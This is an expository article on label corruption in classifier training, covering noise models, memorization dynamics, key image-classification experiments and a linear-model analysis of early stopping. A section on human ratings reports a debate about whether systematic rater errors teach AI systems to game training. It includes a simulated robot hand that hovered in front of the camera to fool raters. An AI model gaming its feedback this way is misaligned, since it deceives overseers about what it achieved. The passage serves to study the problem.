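# Label corruption and training dynamics: when and why noisy examples late in training affect a classifier most

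## What label corruption is, and two meanings of "late in training"

Label corruption is the presence of wrong labels in a classifier's training data, with the inputs unchanged. For example, a photograph of a cat might be labeled "dog", or a legitimate email "spam". These errors come from careless annotators, ambiguous cases, automatic labeling and, less often, people who want the system to fail.

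A classifier trained on partly wrong labels can end up nearly as good as one trained on clean labels, or much worse, and model size alone does not determine which. Researchers have therefore studied which labels a model fits first and when training stops. They often claim that wrong labels do most of their damage late in training. "Late" can mean two different things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other.

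### How a classifier learns from labels

A classifier assigns each input to one of several classes. For example, a simple spam filter might receive one number x for each message and have one adjustable parameter, w. It computes p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), the estimated probability that the message is spam, and labels the message spam when p exceeds one half. Suppose there are ten messages with inputs −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Those with negative inputs are legitimate (label 0) and those with positive inputs are spam (label 1). Any positive w classifies all ten correctly, while any negative w gets all ten wrong.

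Training adjusts w to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly a prediction fits a label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. Its slope with respect to w, the gradient, is (p − y)x, where y is the label. A gradient step moves w against the slope, to w − η(p − y)x, where η is the step size, or learning rate. If w starts at 0 and η = 0.1, the message x = 5 with its correct label 1 has a prediction of 0.5 and a gradient of −2.5, so w moves to 0.25. The filter now gives this message a spam probability of 0.78, and the loss on it has fallen from 0.69 to 0.25. With the wrong label 0, the step is the same size in the opposite direction, so w moves to −0.25 and the spam probability falls to 0.22.

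Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes such steps on one randomly drawn example at a time, or on a small random group called a mini-batch. Full-batch gradient descent uses the whole dataset at every step. An epoch is one pass through the data. The textbook *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) recommends a fresh random shuffle before each epoch, which keeps any example from systematically coming last. The same rule applies to deep networks, which have millions of parameters instead of one.

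### Four kinds of noise on the same ten messages

Theorists classify labeling errors by how much freedom their source has. The table applies four noise models to the ten messages, from weakest to strongest. Changed entries are in bold.

| Message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| True label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
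| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** | **1** | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| Bounded (Massart) | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** | **1** | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial | **1** | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | **0** |
| Malicious | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0, and x = 100** |

Under random label noise, each example's label flips independently with a fixed probability η below one half. Here η is 0.4, and the labels of messages 4, 5, 6 and 10 have flipped. Bounded noise, or Massart noise, lets the flipping probability vary from input to input, up to a bound below one half. This suits human annotators, who err more often on borderline cases, and in the table the errors are next to the boundary between the classes. *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (Talwar, 2020) defines adversarial label noise as noise in which an opponent may flip any labels, up to a fixed fraction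 of the dataset, but cannot change the inputs. Talwar treats Massart noise as a special case of this. Malicious noise lets the opponent change the inputs as well, so it goes beyond label corruption proper, but it is the most severe corruption a learner might face.

The number of wrong labels is a poor guide to the damage. Training the one-parameter filter to its lowest loss on the random row gives a positive w, so the filter classifies all ten messages correctly even though four of its ten training labels were wrong. The bounded row gives the same result. The adversarial row also has four wrong labels, but the opponent put them on the messages farthest from the boundary, which have the largest inputs and so the largest gradients. Training on this row gives a negative w, and the filter gets every message wrong. On the malicious row, a single rewritten message is enough to produce this result.

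Random noise is mild in general, not just in this example, and Diochnos (2026) explains why in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. A classifier with true error rate R disagrees with a noisy label when exactly one of them is wrong, so its rate of disagreement is (1 − η)R + η(1 − R) = η + (1 − 2η)R. At η = 0.4, a perfect classifier disagrees with 40% of the labels, and one with a true error of 10% disagrees with 42%. The better classifier still disagrees less, and although the gap has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 2, more data can make up for that. An opponent who chooses which examples to mislabel can destroy this ordering. In one of Diochnos's examples, relabeling slightly more than ε/2 of the data forces a learner that minimizes its training errors to a true error of at least ε. Against malicious noise, a classic theorem of Kearns and Li shows that no learner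 can guarantee an error below ε once the noise rate reaches ε/(1 + ε), which is about 1% for a target error of 1%.

Diochnos's survey uses "malicious classification noise" for a milder process than a poisoning attack: positions are chosen at random, and the opponent only decides whether to flip the labels there. If the opponent also chooses the positions, the survey calls it a poisoning attack. A "randomly relabeled" example may still have the right label, because a label drawn uniformly from all classes sometimes matches the true one (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026, *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*). With ten classes, relabeling 40% of a dataset gives about 36% of its examples wrong labels.

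### Capacity and dynamics

These results concern the classifier that best fits the training labels, however the learner reached it, so they don't involve time. The traditional worry about wrong labels doesn't involve time either. It is about capacity, the range of labelings a model can fit, for which researchers often use the number of parameters as a proxy. The one-parameter filter can produce only two labelings of the ten messages, all right or all wrong, so it can't reproduce four scattered errors. A model with a separate adjustable number for each message could produce all 1,024 possible labelings. On the capacity view, a model that can fit any labels will also fit the wrong ones, which should ruin it.

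The premise is true of modern networks. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that standard image classifiers can fit even completely random labels. The conclusion is less certain. A model's capacity determines which labelings it can fit, but does not determine which it fits first during training, or how it behaves on new inputs after it reaches interpolation (fitting every training label, including the wrong ones).

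The dynamics view emphasizes the path that the parameters take, which depends on the loss, the data order, the step size, the starting point and the stopping time. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) summarizes the usual picture, in which training first learns structure that many examples share and only later fits labels that the inputs cannot predict. This is the argument for early stopping, which means ending training before the model fits all the training labels. If this picture is right, a network trained on one dataset can perform well at epoch 20 and poorly at epoch 200, even though its capacity hasn't changed.

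The path matters, but networks don't always fit wrong labels last, and fitting them doesn't always do harm. In the arithmetic tasks of *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks under full-batch training fitted the noisy labels before the clean ones. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová themselves report large, deep networks that fit the noise without visible harm.

### Two questions behind one word

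In the first case, the model trains repeatedly on a fixed dataset that includes wrong labels, and the question is whether those labels gain weight as training goes on. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for cross-entropy, the label affects an example's gradient only through the difference p − y, in deep networks as well as in the toy filter. The size of that difference is the example's weight.

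Suppose that only message 10 has a wrong label. At w = 0 every message has weight 0.5, so message 10 accounts for a tenth of the total. As w grows, the predictions on the nine correct messages approach their labels and their weights shrink, while the weight of message 10 rises. Full-batch descent with small steps passes w = 0.4 on its way to the minimum near 0.47, and at that point message 10 accounts for 27% of the total. Its share grows even though training uses it exactly as often in the last epoch as in the first.

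The other question, about data order, is whether corrupted examples confined to a late stretch of training do more harm than those confined to an early one. This matters in practice for large language models because they often train on each example just once, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) notes.

Suppose the toy filter starts from w = 0 with η = 0.1 and trains on the message x = 5 twice, once with the correct label and once with the wrong one. If the correct label comes first, w goes to 0.25 and then to −0.14, and the filter misclassifies the message. In the reverse order, w ends at +0.14 and the filter classifies the message correctly. This is a recency effect, meaning that examples processed near the end have more influence on the final model. But if the step size is halved for the second step, the first example has more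 influence. Training schedules commonly shrink the step size over time, so recency is not guaranteed even in a model this simple.

Wang and colleagues use an approximation that contains both forces. The effect on the final test loss of removing one example from step s is roughly

η_s · g_test · (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) ⋯ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) · g_s

where g_s is the example's gradient at that step, g_test is the gradient of the test loss at the end, I is the identity matrix, and each H is the curvature of the loss at a later step. With positive curvature and small steps, every factor in the product shrinks the example's effect a little, which favors late examples. The leading η_s favors early ones when step sizes decay. In the language model that they examined, influence was high in a brief opening phase, low for a long stretch, and rising again toward the end. They were measuring ordinary training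 text, though, and not wrong labels.

Experiments that corrupt the data for only part of training have also found that the damage peaks early. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) blurred a network's training images for 40 epochs, starting at different points in training. Blur did the most lasting damage when it began around epoch 30, during the rapid early phase of learning, and little or none when it began later. But blur corrupts inputs, and when they randomly permuted the output labels instead, the network recovered its normal accuracy soon after the correct labels returned. This is good evidence that early label errors can be undone, but it doesn't test errors at the very end of training, with no clean training after them.

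The learning rate also complicates the blur result. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that restarting the learning rate after the defective epochs almost closes the performance gap. The learning rate cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Achille and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a fixed rate, over a longer time scale.

Answering one of the two questions does not answer the other. Wrong labels can supply a growing share of the gradient in a fixed dataset without the late epochs causing most of the harm. The total gradient usually shrinks as the model fits its data, so even a large share of it may move the parameters very little, and the wrong labels have been acting since the first epoch. Measuring what the late epochs contribute requires removing the wrong labels from those epochs and seeing what changes. A recency effect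 does not require the wrong labels' share of the gradient to grow. It can appear in a single pass, where no example repeats, because no clean steps follow to undo the damage. Harm from a purely corrupted final stretch also does not show what the same examples would do in a shuffled dataset, where correct examples counteract them in every epoch.

### What researchers measure

Five measurements do most of the work in this field:

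- Clean test accuracy over time is the accuracy on new, correctly labeled examples, recorded after each epoch.
- The memorized fraction is the share of corrupted training examples for which the model predicts the wrong label they carry.
- The gradient share is the fraction of the total gradient weight that comes from wrongly labeled examples at a given moment.
- In a time-window experiment, researchers confine the corruption to one stretch of training, move that stretch earlier or later, and compare the final models.
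- The estimated influence of a single training step is the predicted change in the final loss if one example had been missing from that step alone.

The memorized fraction is the easiest of these to misread. Baygorrea and Gomes track it alongside the retained fraction, the share of corrupted examples for which the network still predicts the true class. The two need not add up to one, because the network can also predict a third class. The researchers also subtract a chance level from the memorized fraction, because a network that makes mistakes will sometimes predict the corrupted label accidentally. With ten classes and a 20% error rate spread evenly over the wrong classes, this happens on about 2% of the corrupted examples before the network has memorized anything.

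## Image classifiers trained on far more random labels than true ones

Chiyuan Zhang and four colleagues discovered that image classifiers can fit completely random labels. Two findings from 2017 seemed hard to reconcile with this. One group found that networks learn the patterns many examples share before they memorize individual labels. Another trained a network on 100 randomly labeled images of handwritten digits for every correctly labeled one, and it still recognized new digits with over 90% accuracy. It isn't obvious why a network that can memorize random labels wouldn't just memorize these.

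### Networks that fit random labels

The experiments in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* used two datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. For the random-label runs, the researchers drew a label for every image once and kept it fixed, so an image carried the same label in every epoch. They left the network and its training settings unchanged. These are the results without regularization, which covers devices such as penalties on large weights that discourage overfitting:

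| Network and dataset | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Networks trained on random labels had chance-level test accuracy because there was no relationship between images and labels to learn. However, they fitted the random labels surprisingly easily, taking only a small constant factor longer to train than on true labels. Even with two common kinds of regularization, Inception V3 still fitted 91% of the random ImageNet labels.

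This was a problem for theories that explain good test performance by limited capacity. Such theories bound the gap between training and test error with a measure of how well a class of models can fit arbitrary labels. One such measure, Rademacher complexity, is

R = E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

where each σᵢ is a random label of +1 or −1, h ranges over the classifiers that the model can represent, and n is the number of examples. For the one-parameter spam filter and its ten messages, R is about 0.25. For a model with a separate number for each message it is 1, the maximum. Networks that fit random labels perfectly also score about 1, and at that value the bound rules nothing out.

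The table supports the same point without any theory. The small Inception network had the same capacity in both CIFAR-10 runs, but the gap between training and test accuracy was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if the networks had been limited to a simple class of models, random labels would have produced high training error, which they didn't.

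Zhang and colleagues also tried intermediate cases, giving each CIFAR-10 image a random label with probability p. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every p, and their test error rose steadily toward 90% as p approached 1. So these networks could use the signal that remained in the labels, but fitting the noise made them less accurate on test images.

### Shared patterns before memorization

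In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) asked whether networks learn real data the same way they learn noise. They trained a network for one epoch from 100 random starting points and recorded which images it classified correctly each time. On real data, it classified some images correctly almost every time and others wrongly almost every time. On random data, the images differed much less in how often it classified them correctly. If the network memorized each image separately, all the images would be about equally hard to learn, so the easy images suggest that it learns patterns many images share.

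They then gave random labels to 20% to 80% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, and fell as it fitted the rest. The boundaries it learned between classes also became more complex as accuracy fell. To measure this, they counted the held-out images whose predicted class would change if the pixels were altered slightly, and the count rose sharply as the network began fitting the random labels.

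The same network performed better earlier in training on the same data, which is evidence for a late effect in a fixed dataset. The researchers inferred the order of learning from the two accuracy curves and did not follow the corrupted images separately. The result also fits the earlier experiments, where Zhang and colleagues saw no benefit from early stopping on CIFAR-10 with true labels, as expected if early stopping mainly prevents the fitting of noise.

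Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, greatly slowed the memorization of random labels while only slightly reducing accuracy on real data. Regularization therefore affects how fast networks memorize, even if it does not explain why they generalize.

### Why the true label still leads

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept all the correctly labeled examples and added α randomly labeled ones for each. At α = 100, the highest level they tested on MNIST, a four-layer convolutional network reached 91% accuracy on clean test images. A 101-layer network reached 85% on CIFAR-10 at α = 10. On ImageNet at α = 5, an 18-layer network ranked the true class among its top five predictions for 70% of images.

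These numbers are less surprising given that the true label is still, on average, the most common label for each image. In the main experiments, the added examples were further copies of the same images. At α = 100, a picture of a 7 therefore appears 101 times, once with its true label and 100 times with a label drawn uniformly from the ten digits. About ten of those random labels are also 7, so the picture gets about 11 correct labels and 90 wrong ones, but the wrong ones are spread over nine digits, with about 10 for each.

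With m classes, the true label's share is 1/(1 + α) + α/(m(1 + α)), and each wrong label's share is α/(m(1 + α)). The difference is 1/(1 + α), which shrinks as noise is added but never reaches zero. Dilution with uniform noise can't make a wrong label the most common, however much of it there is. Flipping labels can, as this table of 101 labels for a 7 shows:

| How the labels arise | Labeled 7 | Labeled 1 | Each of the other eight digits | Most common |
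|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution with 100 random labels | 11 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| 100 labels flipped evenly to wrong digits | 1 | about 11 | about 11 | A wrong digit |
| Wrong labels leaning toward 1 | 11 | 18 | 9 | 1 |
| 50 labels flipped to 1 | 51 | 50 | 0 | 7 |

When errors are spread evenly over ten classes, the true label remains the most common until 90% of the labels are wrong, but if all the errors fall on one class, that limit drops to 50%, as in a problem with only two classes. The third row has the same number of wrong labels as the first, but a network that learned the most common label would classify the 7 as a 1.

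The true label's lead of 11 to 10 is also only an average. The count for each digit varies by about three from image to image, so on any one image some wrong label is usually ahead by chance. The true label is the most common one for only about one image in six, so a network that memorized each image's most common label would get most of its own training images wrong. The network has to pool evidence across images, which is why learning shared patterns first matters so much here. MNIST has about 6,000 images of each digit, so the 7s together have about 66,000 correct labels and 60,000 of each wrong one, a lead far larger than the chance variation of a few hundred.

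Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, give a general version of this argument. They define the relative signal strength of an input as the lead of the most probable noisy label over a rival, divided by the same lead under clean labels, taking the rival for which this ratio is smallest. If the true label is certain, a noisy distribution of 0.6 on the true class and 0.3 and 0.1 on two others has a strength of 0.3. If a wrong class is the most probable, the strength is zero. They prove that a classifier chosen simply to make the fewest errors on N noisy labels has an expected excess error of at most about

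ε + (1/κ)√(V/N)

up to logarithmic factors. Here ε is the share of inputs with a signal strength of κ or less, and V measures the capacity of the class of classifiers, which must include the best classifier for the noisy labels. They also prove that no learning method can do much better in the worst case, since some error on the low-signal inputs is unavoidable.

Dilution has a signal strength of 1/(1 + α) on every input. With n clean examples, N is (1 + α)n, and the second term becomes √((1 + α)V/n). To keep this term constant, n must grow in proportion to 1 + α. Rolnick and colleagues measured a similar growth rate. Their network needed about 2,000 clean MNIST labels for 90% accuracy at α = 10 and about 10,000 at α = 50, and they describe the requirement as growing slightly faster than linearly.

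The need for clean examples also explains much of the contrast with the earlier experiments, where adding noise always reduced the number of correct labels. Replacing MNIST labels to reach α = 100 would leave only about 600 of the 60,000 images with labels guaranteed to be correct, which is far too few. Rolnick and colleagues conclude that losing correct examples does more damage than adding noisy ones.

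They also tested uneven errors on MNIST, with 20 noisy labels per clean one. They gradually raised the frequency of one wrong digit until it matched that of the true digit. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise for most of the range and fell only near the tie. It made little difference whether networks easily confuse the favored wrong digit with the true one. They did not test beyond the tie, where the theory predicts that the network would learn the wrong digit.

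In the main MNIST experiment, copies of the same image carry conflicting labels, so no network can fit them all. But in a smaller test, Rolnick and colleagues put the random labels on different images and got almost the same accuracy. A network could in principle memorize all of those labels, and might well do so after long enough training. They report no stopping rule, so it is unclear how close their networks came to doing this.

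A partial reproduction with the same title, *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2024), assumed that the original experiments used early stopping. It found the same trends on MNIST but much lower accuracy, with most networks below 60% at α = 50, where the original networks were in the high 80s. This is weak evidence against the original numbers because the reproduction used one random seed, its architectures were guesses, and a reversed comparison in its code marks the checkpoint with the lowest validation accuracy as the best.

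### Batch size, learning rate and network size

Rolnick and colleagues varied the batch size from 32 to 256 on MNIST and found that larger batches made the classifier more robust to noise. They attribute this to the gradients from random labels roughly canceling within a batch, while those from the slightly more common correct labels add up.

The gradient for a digit's score is the predicted probability minus the label. If an untrained network gives each digit a probability of 0.1, the gradient for a clean image is −0.9 on the true digit and +0.1 on each of the others. Averaged over all the labels at α = 100, these become about −0.0089 and +0.00099, so the noise divides the gradient by 101 without changing its direction. Training on these averages would end with a probability of about 10.9% for the true digit and 9.9% for each wrong one. The network would be almost completely unsure, but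 it would still pick the right digit, which is all that accuracy measures.

A batch must include roughly 1,200 labels for images of one digit before this signal in the average score for the true digit is as large as its random variation. A batch of 128 is therefore mostly noise, and the network can learn only by accumulating small effects over many steps. This may also be why a lower learning rate helps, since the parameters then move little between batches and the random steps can cancel out. On CIFAR-10, the best learning rate for clean data was 1, but training at that rate became unstable once the researchers added noise.

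To simulate an infinitely large batch, they replaced the noisy labels with their exact average effect on the loss. Accuracy then no longer declined as α increased. The simulation slightly overstates the benefit of large batches, because it removes both the randomness in which examples each batch contains and the randomness in the labels of a finite dataset. Full-batch training on real noisy data would still have the label randomness. The comparison of ordinary batch sizes doesn't have this problem.

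Batch size and learning rate change how a network trains but not what it can represent, so both results favor the dynamics view. They aren't evidence that noise is most harmful late in training, because clean and random labels were mixed throughout and no experiment moved the random ones to the beginning or end.

The effect of network size is harder to interpret. At α = 100 on MNIST, a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, fell to 40% accuracy while the convolutional network stayed at 91%. On CIFAR-10, the 101-layer network lost accuracy more slowly than smaller ones. These results are the opposite of the traditional worry that wrong labels harm higher-capacity networks more, and of what the capacity term in Zhu and colleagues' bound would suggest. However, the bound only limits the error from above, and it assumes that the class of networks includes a good classifier, which may not be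 true of perceptrons.

These networks differed in design as well as size, and parameter counts alone predict little about accuracy. On clean CIFAR-10 images without regularization, Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network reached 86% with 1.65 million parameters, while a fully connected network with 1.74 million reached only 52%. Arpit and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by varying the width of one kind of network. On MNIST, the best validation accuracy required a wider network when the data contained noise. They suggest that extra capacity lets a network fit the noise without interfering with the real patterns. But they found no relationship between capacity and validation accuracy for random labels on CIFAR-10, so the effect of capacity depends on the data as well as the architecture.

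### The dispute over human ratings

The MNIST result also appears in an argument about the safety of advanced AI, in Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024) between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Developers commonly fine-tune language models on human ratings, and raters make mistakes. Simplicia grants that systematic errors in ratings could plausibly teach an AI to game its training. But she points out that networks can learn MNIST from twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the true label stays slightly ahead of the most common wrong one. She asks why biased ratings wouldn't just cause a small loss of performance instead of a catastrophe. A mail carrier interrupts the conversation before they return to her question.

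Commenters answered with an argument from *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will be lethal. In the twentieth item, Yudkowsky argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", and that a system which learns their feedback faithfully will learn those errors too. One commenter argued that the MNIST study supports this. The true label was the most common at every setting before the tie, and accuracy dropped from near 90% to about 50% at the tie. A network should therefore learn the wrong answer where raters usually give it.

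An opponent replied that mislabeling a digit often, but less than half the time, is also a regular and predictable error. If such errors were so dangerous, accuracy should have fallen steadily as they became more common, but it barely changed. The critic thought this was because of how the study scored predictions. A network that sees 1s labeled as 7s a fifth of the time should give 7 a probability of about 20% and still answer 1, so accuracy would hold until the wrong label became more common than the true one, and then collapse. A further reply noted that accuracy on ImageNet fell at noise levels where the true label was still much more common than any wrong one. A shortage of clean examples can explain this drop, since the number needed grows with the noise. The two sides also disagreed about networks trained on a weaker model's labels.

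Part of the confusion came from Davis's original wording, which had "twenty wrong labels" for every correct one. A reader pointed out that this is impossible with ten digits. If each of the nine wrong digits is less common than the true one, the ratio of wrong labels to correct ones must be below nine to one. Davis agreed, blamed a misread figure and changed the phrase to "twenty noisy labels". In Davis's own example, a digit gets 10 guaranteed labels and 200 random ones, which gives 30 correct labels and 180 wrong ones (20 for each wrong digit), a ratio of six wrong labels to one correct.

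With the correction, the study is good evidence that networks tolerate errors that are frequent but scattered. It doesn't provide evidence about cases where raters mostly agree on a wrong answer. In those cases, the lower bound of Zhu and colleagues supports the critics, because more labels of the same kind don't remove the error. An experiment with random labels can't show how often human raters are wrong in this way.

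The critics also doubted the analogy because test accuracy averages over typical images, whereas training a system to get high ratings may steer it toward the cases that raters misjudge. Their example was a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between a ball and the camera, so that human raters thought it had grasped the ball. Davis replied that the robot had learned everything from ratings, while language models get most of their abilities from earlier training on text, and developers can penalize them for straying far from that earlier training. Davis cited an experiment in which people preferred text summaries produced after a little tuning toward predicted ratings to those produced without it, but liked the summaries less and less as the tuning went further.

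## Logistic regression on two clusters: how wrong labels come to dominate the gradient

Arpit and colleagues trained networks on partly random labels, and the networks seemed to learn shared patterns before they memorized individual labels. Liu and colleagues proved that a linear classifier can learn in the same order, so this order does not require depth. In their account, memorization follows because the wrong labels contribute a growing share of the gradient, as they did in the spam filter. The model is simple enough that we can calculate how strong this effect is and check what happens to it under other losses.

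### Two clusters and a linear classifier

Each input x is a point in d dimensions. One class is centered at v, a vector of length 1, and the other at −v, both with Gaussian scatter of standard deviation σ in every dimension. The centers are 2 units apart, so with σ = 0.1 the classes hardly overlap along the line that joins them. But the scatter adds up across dimensions, and a typical point lies about σ√d from its center, which is 3 units when d = 900. Most points are then farther from their own center than the two centers are from each other, and the difficulty is finding the one direction in which the classes differ. The best boundary is the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to v.

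Liu and colleagues add noise by giving each label a probability Δ of being replaced by a fair coin flip. Half of these flips give the right label, so the fraction of wrong labels is Δ/2. For example, 20% wrong labels means Δ = 0.4.

The classifier works like the spam filter but has one adjustable number per dimension, collected in a vector θ. The score θ·x takes the place of wx in the formula for p, the probability of the first class, and full-batch gradient descent lowers the cross-entropy. With y = 1 for the first class and y = 0 for the second, the gradient over n examples is

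(1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

This is the spam filter's gradient with vectors in place of single numbers, so an example's weight is again the absolute difference between its prediction and its label. In high dimensions all the inputs have nearly the same length, so no example has an outsized effect because of its position, unlike the emails the opponent chose.

### From 20% of the weight to 83%

Suppose that 20% of the labels are wrong and that the model starts by giving both classes a probability of 50%. Every example then has a weight of 0.5, and the gradient share of the wrong labels is 20%. If the model later gives the true class a probability q on every example, correctly labeled examples have a weight of 1 − q and wrongly labeled ones a weight of q. The gradient share of the wrong labels is

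0.2q / (0.2q + 0.8(1 − q))

| Probability of the true class | Weight if the label is correct | Weight if the label is wrong | Average weight | Gradient share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 50% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 83% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 96% |

At 95%, the wrong labels have about 83% of the weight, although they are still only a fifth of the data.

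The gradient share is calculated from the examples' weights, not the length of the summed gradient, and the two can differ a lot because vectors can cancel. Correct labels push θ toward v and wrong labels push it away. When the model gives the true class 80% on every example, these pushes cancel exactly. Above 80%, the wrong labels would pull θ back, so gradient descent from a neutral start wouldn't bring the model to 95% for the true class on every example, and the 95% row only illustrates the arithmetic.

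At 80%, the remaining gradient comes from the scatter. With 1,000 points in 900 dimensions and σ = 0.1, it is about an eighth as long as it was at the start, and all of it is perpendicular to v, so it no longer improves the boundary. The wrong labels dominate this gradient, contributing about four-fifths of its squared length with only half the weight.

### What Liu and colleagues proved

The theorem applies when σ is small enough and the dimension d lies between (1 − Δ/2)n and n. With 20% wrong labels and 1,000 examples, that means between 800 and 1,000 dimensions. As n and d grow together, three things happen with a probability that approaches 1:

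- Early learning succeeds. Up to some step T, the descent direction stays well aligned with v, with a cosine of at least 1/6, whereas a random direction would have a cosine near zero. The share of mislabeled examples that the classifier assigns to their true class rises from about half to more than 99.99%.
- The weights move apart. Between the start and step T, the average squared weight of the correctly labeled examples falls and that of the wrongly labeled ones rises.
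- Memorization follows. If training continues indefinitely, the classifier fits every label, including the wrong ones.

The proof of early learning starts from a random θ. In high dimensions, this θ is almost perpendicular to v, so the scores are close to zero and all the weights are close to 0.5. The descent direction is then roughly the average of the inputs, each multiplied by the sign of its label. The correct labels contribute 0.8v to this average and the wrong ones −0.2v, which leaves 0.6v. The scatter mostly averages out, to a length of about σ√(d/n), or less than 0.1 when σ = 0.1. The correctly labelled majority therefore determines the direction, and Liu and colleagues show that this remains true until θ·v reaches 0.1. T is the step at which θ·v reaches that value, and it is at least a constant divided by the step size.

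Memorization depends on the dimensions perpendicular to v. Once θ is aligned with v, the examples' contributions to the gradient along v increasingly cancel, and the gradient turns toward the other directions. Each example's scatter is almost perpendicular to the others', so moving θ along one example's scatter changes that example's score and hardly affects the rest. The model can therefore fit a wrong label without losing much of what it has learned.

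Liu and colleagues prove by counting that there are enough of these directions. When d is close to n, a boundary through the origin in d dimensions can produce all but relatively few of the 2ⁿ possible labelings of n points. Even if the labelings it can't produce were the most likely ones under the noise, they would have at most about n − d errors. With 1,000 points in 900 dimensions, that is about 100 errors, but a 20% error rate produces about 200. So some boundary almost certainly fits all the noisy labels, and by a known result about logistic regression, gradient descent will then find one.

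This explains why the condition, oddly, requires more dimensions when fewer labels are wrong. The counting argument works whenever the condition holds, but memorization can also happen without it.

The theorem proves that the wrong labels begin to gain weight in the gradient and that the model eventually fits them. This is less than its usual summary suggests, because it doesn't prove that they dominate the gradient in between, or establish when they would. At step T, the model gives the true class a probability of only about 52.5%, so with 20% wrong labels, their share of the gradient has risen to just 22%. The model already assigns the mislabeled examples to their true class because the clusters are so tight that a slight tilt toward v separates them. How tight they must be isn't stated, but with 20% wrong labels, and after correcting an inverted constant, the proof requires σ to be below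 one millionth.

The evidence that wrong labels come to dominate the gradient is experimental. In the supplement to their paper, *Theoretical analysis of early learning and memorization in a linear model*, Liu and colleagues trained the linear model on 50 points in 100 dimensions, with σ = 0.1 and 40% of the labels flipped. It first predicted the true class for many of the mislabeled points and later memorized their wrong labels. The theorem doesn't cover this simulation, which has more dimensions than points, but that makes memorization easier. They also measured the examples' weights in the gradient for a ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise. Correct labels dominated early, but their weights then shrank and the wrong labels became dominant.

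For the network, they tracked the true-class entry of prediction minus label. If a ten-class network starts with uniform predictions, this entry has a size of 0.9 for a correct label and 0.1 for a wrong one, so correct labels have a larger initial advantage than in the two-class model. The network also differs because prediction minus label is multiplied by a matrix of derivatives that varies from example to example, so two examples with the same difference can have gradients of different lengths. Other researchers have proved versions of the two stages for some networks.

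### When memorization costs accuracy

Liu and colleagues' theorem describes predictions on the training set and doesn't establish how much memorization harms accuracy on new examples. In linear models, that harm depends on the dimension and the shape of the scatter.

Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, studied two clusters whose scatter is wide in a few directions and rapidly narrower in the rest. In their simulation, with 972 examples in 3,888 dimensions and 10% of labels flipped, test error fell at first, then rose as the classifier came close to fitting every training label. They proved that no method can beat gradient descent stopped at the right time by more than a constant factor. If the variance of the scatter in the i-th direction falls like 1/i², the excess error over the best possible classifier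 shrinks like n^(−2/3). But when the dimension is about n log n, every linear classifier that fits all the training labels has an excess error of at least about 1/log n. Ignoring constants, reducing the excess to 1% takes about 1,000 examples with early stopping and about 10⁴³ when fitting all the labels. The right stopping time depends on the length of the ideal θ, which a practitioner wouldn't know.

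This is strong evidence that late training can do harm, but wrong labels aren't the only cause. When the error is measured on true labels, Buna and colleagues' lower bound for interpolation is the same at every flip rate below one half, including zero. Their clusters overlap, so some correctly labeled points lie on the wrong side of even the best boundary. Fitting these points distorts the classifier in the same way as fitting wrong labels.

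A model's predicted probabilities can get worse even when its predicted classes don't. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved that if training labels contain unavoidable randomness and the model can fit them all, θ grows without limit as training continues. The model becomes ever more confident, so its cross-entropy on new examples also goes to infinity. If training stops at a well-chosen time, the model's probabilities instead approach the true ones as the dataset grows.

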